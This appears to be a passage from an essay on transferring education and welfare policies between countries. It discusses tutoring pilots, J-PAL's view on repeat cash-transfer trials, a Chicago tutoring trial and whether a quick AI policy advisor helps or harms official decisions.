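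If the council can cancel after a year, it can skip a separate pilot, start tutoring in every school, and stop if scores don't improve. This is the better choice whenever p is above one half. The council still needs a way to tell whether tutoring caused any improvement, such as introducing it a few months later in some schools. Moore and colleagues likewise suggest that when uncertainty is low, a team can go straight to full implementation and evaluate the programme as it runs.

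Requiring a new trial in every country would also be wasteful. J-PAL runs such trials, but says it doesn't always recommend one. Researchers had already published more than 30 analyses of ten randomised trials of conditional cash transfers in nine countries, and J-PAL thought the money for another would usually be better spent on trials of untested policies.

Strict checks can block good transfers as well as bad ones. Researchers in Chicago wanted to help teenage boys who were years behind in mathematics. They drew on studies of intensive tutoring in Texas and on trials in Kenya and India, where children learned more when teaching matched their level. A filter for similar countries would have excluded the Kenyan and Indian trials. An average of all tutoring studies would have left out a Kenyan trial in which textbooks helped only the best pupils, which suggested that lessons were too advanced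 for the rest. The researchers tested the Chicago programme, which gave each tutor two pupils, in a randomised trial instead of assuming that it would work, and it produced large gains.

Adapting a programme takes time too, and it may not work. In *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues (2019) report growing evidence that adapted interventions do better than those transferred unchanged, but they also cite some that failed after extensive adaptation.

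Defenders of a quick, imperfect advisor can add that officials without one may be even less careful. California and Bangladesh both adopted programmes from elsewhere without securing what those programmes needed, and no AI was involved. Rao's finding also suggests that ministries without an AI advisor don't usually weigh every evaluation. This argument for an imperfect advisor is fair but indirect. An advisor could also make decisions worse by giving many governments the same mistaken recommendation, or by persuading officials who would otherwise have hesitated.

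There is little reason to skip the quick checks. In Rwanda, the decisive survey took two weeks, and the council needs only a phone call. A large pilot or a study of bias in local data makes sense when a programme is expensive, hard to reverse or potentially harmful, and when the findings could change the decision.
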